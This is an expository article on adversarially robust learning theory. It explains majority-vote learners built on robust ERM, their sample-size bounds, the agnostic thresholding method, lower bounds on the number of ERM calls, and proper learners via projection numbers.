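A learner with an average risk of 0.05 can still have a risk of 0.5 on one sample in ten. Both 2026 papers close this gap with a technique that Ishaq Aden-Ali, Yeshwanth Cherapanamjeri, Abhishek Shetty and Nikita Zhivotovskiy developed in 2023 for ordinary classification.

For each t from about n/4 to n − 1, we build a vote from the first t examples and test it on example t + 1. We first take the tests in order. Each vote does not depend on the example used to test it, so each test is an unbiased estimate of that vote's robust risk. With high probability, the sum of the risks is therefore not much larger than the number of failed tests. We then take the tests from last to first. If we know the first t + 1 examples but not their order, each is equally likely to have come last, so the test fails with probability at most 60d/(t + 1). With high probability,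 the number of failed tests is therefore small.

Together these bound the average robust risk of the votes by a constant times (d + ln(1/delta))/n, with probability at least 1 − delta. The learner then returns the majority of these votes. If the majority errs at some point of a ball, at least half of the votes err at that point, so the majority's robust risk is at most twice the average robust risk of the votes. Montasser's version of the averaging step has a constant of 4.82. With that constant and the bound of 35d, a class with d = 10 needs about 68,000 examples for a robust risk of 0.05 with probability 95%, compared with 7,000 for an expected robust risk of 0.05.

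### When no classifier is perfect

Doubling the risk matters little when it is close to zero. In the agnostic setting, however, the lowest robust risk in the class may be 0.2, and a simple majority vote could then have a robust risk of 0.4. Hanneke and Shaeiri avoid this by keeping the score, the share of classifiers that answer 1 at a point, and learning the score at which the final classifier should switch from 0 to 1.

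Suppose an example has label 0 and the highest score in its ball is 0.3. A rule that answers 1 wherever the score is at least u errs on this example exactly when u is at most 0.3, which is true of 30% of thresholds between 0 and 1. The robust risk averaged over thresholds therefore equals the average of these worst-case score errors, so at least one threshold has robust risk no greater than that average. The learner picks a threshold using a held-out part of the sample, which is easy because thresholds on a single number have VC dimension 1.

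The worst-case score errors are themselves close to the benchmark. On the examples that a subset keeps, robust ERM makes no more robust errors than the best classifier in the class. Whether a subset keeps or omits an example is a coin toss. At fixed witnesses the errors on omitted examples can exceed those on kept examples only as far as the class can match random signs, and the Rademacher complexity limits this by d. Over the whole sample the excess is of order √(dn). To do better when the benchmark is low, the analysis forgives a small error on every example. The final guarantee is a robust risk of at most

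B + C × ( √( B (d + ln(1/delta)) / n ) + (d + ln(1/delta)) / n ),

where B is the lowest robust risk in the class and C is a constant. This matches the lower bound for ordinary learning at every B. Montasser gets the agnostic case by reduction to the realisable one, as in 2019, and his bound has an additional factor of ln² n under the root.

### How many classifiers have to vote

The vote over all subsets would take 2^n runs of robust ERM, but a random selection of subsets is enough. To see this, let the robustly trained classifiers be the sample and the inputs be the rules that label them. These rules have VC dimension d*, so by uniform convergence a selection of order d* + ln(1/delta) classifiers reproduces the share of votes to within 1/4 at every input at once. The counting proof still works, with a constant larger than 60, if an example counts as failed when only a quarter of the relevant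 classifiers err at its witness. For halfspaces on ten measurements, where d* is 10, the explicit formula for uniform convergence gives about 11,800 classifiers.

For ordinary classification, later work reduced the number of classifiers in the vote to three. Montasser proves that no such reduction is possible in general for robust learning. For every d and every sample size, there are classes with VC dimension d and d* = 2^(d+1) − 1 on which any learner that calls robust ERM fewer than d* times can have robust risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3. This holds however the learner combines the returned classifiers, provided it has no other access to the class.

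The case d = 1 shows the obstacle. Here d* is 3, and the class consists of a huge number of classifiers that disagree very little. At each input, at most one classifier gives a different answer from all the others. Suppose that robust ERM has returned two of them, h1 and h2. The class has two inputs that behave as follows:

| Input | h1 | h2 | Every other classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 1 |
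| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Many classifiers fit the sample equally well, so the one with zero robust risk is almost certainly among the others. The learner therefore has to answer 1 at the first input and 0 at the second, but h1 and h2 behave identically on the two. The construction makes many copies of these inputs and shuffles their names separately in each copy, so the training data do not help with a copy that the sample missed, and the learner is wrong there about half the time. With three different classifiers from the class, at most one can disagree with the other two at any input, and the majority is right.

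For general d, the class allows up to 2^d − 1 dissenters at each input. Up to 2^(d+1) − 2 returned classifiers can then be split into two groups, each small enough to be the dissenters at its own input, and the same confusion arises. For d = 20, more than two million runs of robust ERM can be necessary, however many examples the learner has.

### Sample sizes before and after

When some classifier has zero robust risk, the sample size is now of order (d + ln(1/delta))/e for every perturbation set. Before 2026 it depended on the adversary. The table gives the earlier orders, without logarithmic factors in d and 1/e, and an explicit figure for d = 10, a robust risk of 0.05 and a probability of 95%. The figures for lists and slack come from the bound on robust ERM at zero robust training loss.

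| Perturbation sets | Earlier learner | Earlier order | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists of 1,000 | robust ERM | d log k / e | 9,100 |
| Eight-bit images, 32 by 32, radius 8/255 | robust ERM | d log k / e | 5 million |
| Balls in ten dimensions, slack g = 0.1, regular class | robust ERM at the larger radius | d p log(1 + 1/g) / e | 23,800 |
| Any, with d* = 2,047 | boosting and compression | d d* / e | 6.4 million, with constants set to 1 |

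The figure of 68,000 examples for the vote is the same in every row. It is far lower than the figures in the second and fourth rows, but higher than what robust ERM needs for short lists or for balls with slack. For d = 10, the vote has the better guarantee only for lists of more than about 10^46 entries. Much of the 68,000 probably comes from looseness in the proof, so the comparison does not show that robust ERM learns faster on short lists.

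The majority vote in the third row also removes the slack. Its guarantee holds at radius r against the best classifier at radius r, the class need not be regular, and neither the input dimension p nor g appears in the sample size. Robust ERM at a larger radius still has the advantage of training only one classifier.

### Proper learners, training cost and real networks

A vote usually lies outside the class, and on the bit-string class it has to. For some classes, the learner can replace the vote with a single member. Hanneke and Shaeiri use the projection number of a class, which is the smallest integer b ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with their majority vote wherever fewer than a fraction 1/b of them disagree with it. For thresholds b is 2, since the median threshold is itself the majority vote. For intervals b is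 3. If more than two thirds of some intervals contain one point and more than two thirds contain another, then more than a third contain both points and everything between them. The smallest interval around all points that more than two thirds contain therefore covers no point that fewer than a third contain.

When b is finite, replacing the vote by such a member gives a proper learner for every perturbation set, with a sample size of order

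(b d log b + ln(1/delta)) / e.

This covers intervals even with irregular perturbation sets. Classes on which every proper learner fails must have an infinite projection number.

Both 2026 learners assume that robust ERM is available. Montasser proves that an efficient algorithm for robust ERM would make robust learning efficient, as long as d* is moderate, but neither paper supplies such an algorithm. The proof also requires robust ERM to be exact, meaning that every classifier must be right at every permitted point around its training examples. Adversarial training checks only the points that its attack finds, so a network can err at the witness of one of its training examples, and the second count then fails.

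Neither paper tests Hanneke and Shaeiri's suggestion that voting over adversarially trained networks might reduce robust overfitting. Their bound gives no useful guarantee at present dataset sizes. For the ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons and a VC-dimension bound of 6.2 million, it would require about two billion images to guarantee an average robust risk of 0.1, even if some network of that size were perfectly robust.
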